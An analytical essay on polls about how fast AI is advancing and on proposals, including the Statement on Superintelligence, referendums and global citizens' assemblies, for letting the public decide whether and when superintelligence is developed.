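Across the two YouGov polls, 71 per cent agreed that AI was advancing too quickly, but only 55 per cent wanted companies to slow down or stop. Some people apparently dislike the pace but don't want anyone to change it, perhaps because they worry about China. The gap was similar across the parties, at 14 points among Democrats, 16 among independents and 18 among Republicans. The samples also differ, since one poll covered registered voters and the other all adults.

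Offering a "not sure" option also affects poll results. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people about the pace of AI and let them answer "not sure". Fifteen per cent did, and 57 per cent said it was too fast, or 67 per cent of those with an opinion. Fox News warns that "question wording and order can influence results", as its own polls show. In its December 2025 poll, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI, according to *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a summary by the campaign group Public Citizen. A month later, 59 per cent told Fox News that AI was moving too quickly.

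Poll results are more consistent on regulation. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent of respondents wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Distrust extended to politicians. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 39 per cent trusted neither party when AP-NORC asked which would handle AI better.

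### Whether people want a say

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public should make decisions about AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. Few people would choose the billionaires, so the result is weak evidence of how much of a say people want or what they would give up to have it. AI also came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about.

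The poll's sponsor, the non-profit Who Decides, had an interest in the answer. Its founder, Alex Bores, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he launched the group after losing a congressional primary in which a political committee partly funded by OpenAI's president spent more than $7.6 million against him. Yet only half of the voters in this poll said that AI was moving too fast, a smaller share than in any of the five polls above, even though the sponsor's sympathies would suggest a larger one.

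### A ban that public support could lift

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control. Its more than 71,000 signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

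Legislators have taken up the idea of banning superintelligence, so far without success. In September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill for a ban, and the government declined (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). In the United States, a bill from Sanders and Casar would also ban superintelligence (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, 2026).

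*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, describes an argument over how the ban would work. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer and former White House adviser, objected that enforcing it would take a global body with almost unchecked power, and that researchers could hardly prove superintelligence safe while the law kept them from working on it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a statement of principle, but the two conditions also determine when the ban ends, and a vague rule can keep a temporary halt going for a very long time, as Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops shows.

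A reader of the blog asked whether any technology had ever met both conditions. Mitochondrial donation in Britain probably came close, but it affected only a few dozen families and the process took years.

### How to measure public support

The institute's own poll suggests that the measurement could easily go wrong. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the existing lack of regulation. Tegmark turned the second figure into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who was undecided or wanted only modest regulation as an opponent of the race.

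Other polls had similar results, though their questions differed. In September 2026, 68 per cent of voters backed the Sanders and Casar bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). A month later, over half of respondents opposed companies building superintelligence at all, according to Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

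If a ban ended when support reached 60 per cent, the choice of question could matter more than the threshold, given the 22-point spread in the polls on pace. An independent body would need to fix the wording before anyone knew the results, decide how to count undecided people, and repeat the poll so that a week of favourable news would not be enough to end the ban. It would also need to specify which public to poll, since the statement does not.

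People would need to know what they were approving, too. In the University of Maryland's survey *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, registered voters weighed arguments on both sides before giving a view, and they favoured an international agency to regulate large AI projects. Stanford's method goes further by questioning a random sample before and after several hours of discussion. If informed people supported a system and everyone else opposed it, the government would still have a hard choice, but it would know that information explained the difference.

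### The case for and against a vote

A referendum would show more clearly than a poll who had consented, and it could bind a government. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for a democratic decision is strongest when a choice harms or benefits people other than those making it, the people affected cannot opt out, and the stakes justify the cost. Superintelligence would meet all three conditions if it resembles what its developers expect.

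A binding national referendum on AI would need a constitutional amendment in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, because the country has no procedure for holding one. Switzerland could hold one, since 100,000 signatures are enough to force a vote on amending its constitution, but a Swiss ban would stop very little frontier development. The process can also be slow. Ireland took 18 months to get from its citizens' assembly's first weekend on abortion to the referendum, even though people had argued about the question for decades.

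The campaign would also be unusual because campaigners could use the technology being voted on. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes how they already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. AI companies would have the best tools for this and the most to lose from the result. Like Sweden's nuclear vote, a yes-or-no vote on AI would leave politicians to settle the difficult details, such as which models to count and how to inspect them.

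Landemore proposes a faster process that consults more people. Companies would use their chatbots, which reach around a billion people, to ask what AI should and should never do, and would produce a draft global constitution within months. People would then revise it in online discussions, followed by national assemblies, referendums where possible, and a global assembly. Landemore admits that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity, and that models summarising the answers may skew them, since tests have found some models more secular or individualist than any country surveyed. Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. But the fear about superintelligence is that a mistake might be permanent, leaving later generations unable to correct it.

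*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a later essay by Landemore (2026) with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposes that a global citizens' assembly set the pace of development, independently of companies and governments. It compares the AI race to a hunt in which everyone does best by waiting together for a stag, but each hunter will settle for a hare if the others seem likely to leave. Cooperation therefore depends on confidence that others will cooperate, as it did with the trade bans in the ozone treaty. Inspectors would check that developers were keeping to the agreed pace, and the assembly would act as a witness outside any rival's control.

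The argument works only if each country would rather slow down together than win. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Hendrix. A government that believes this will try to take the lead even if it fully trusts its rivals to slow down, so better verification of their compliance would not change its mind.

A global assembly would also need a rule for dividing its seats. If the organisers drew 1,000 members in proportion to population, about 180 would come from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. Americans would have to let an assembly with 96 per cent foreign members decide how fast their companies could work, and the Chinese members might not feel free to disagree with their government. Giving each country the same number of seats would solve neither problem and would give Barbados as many members as India.
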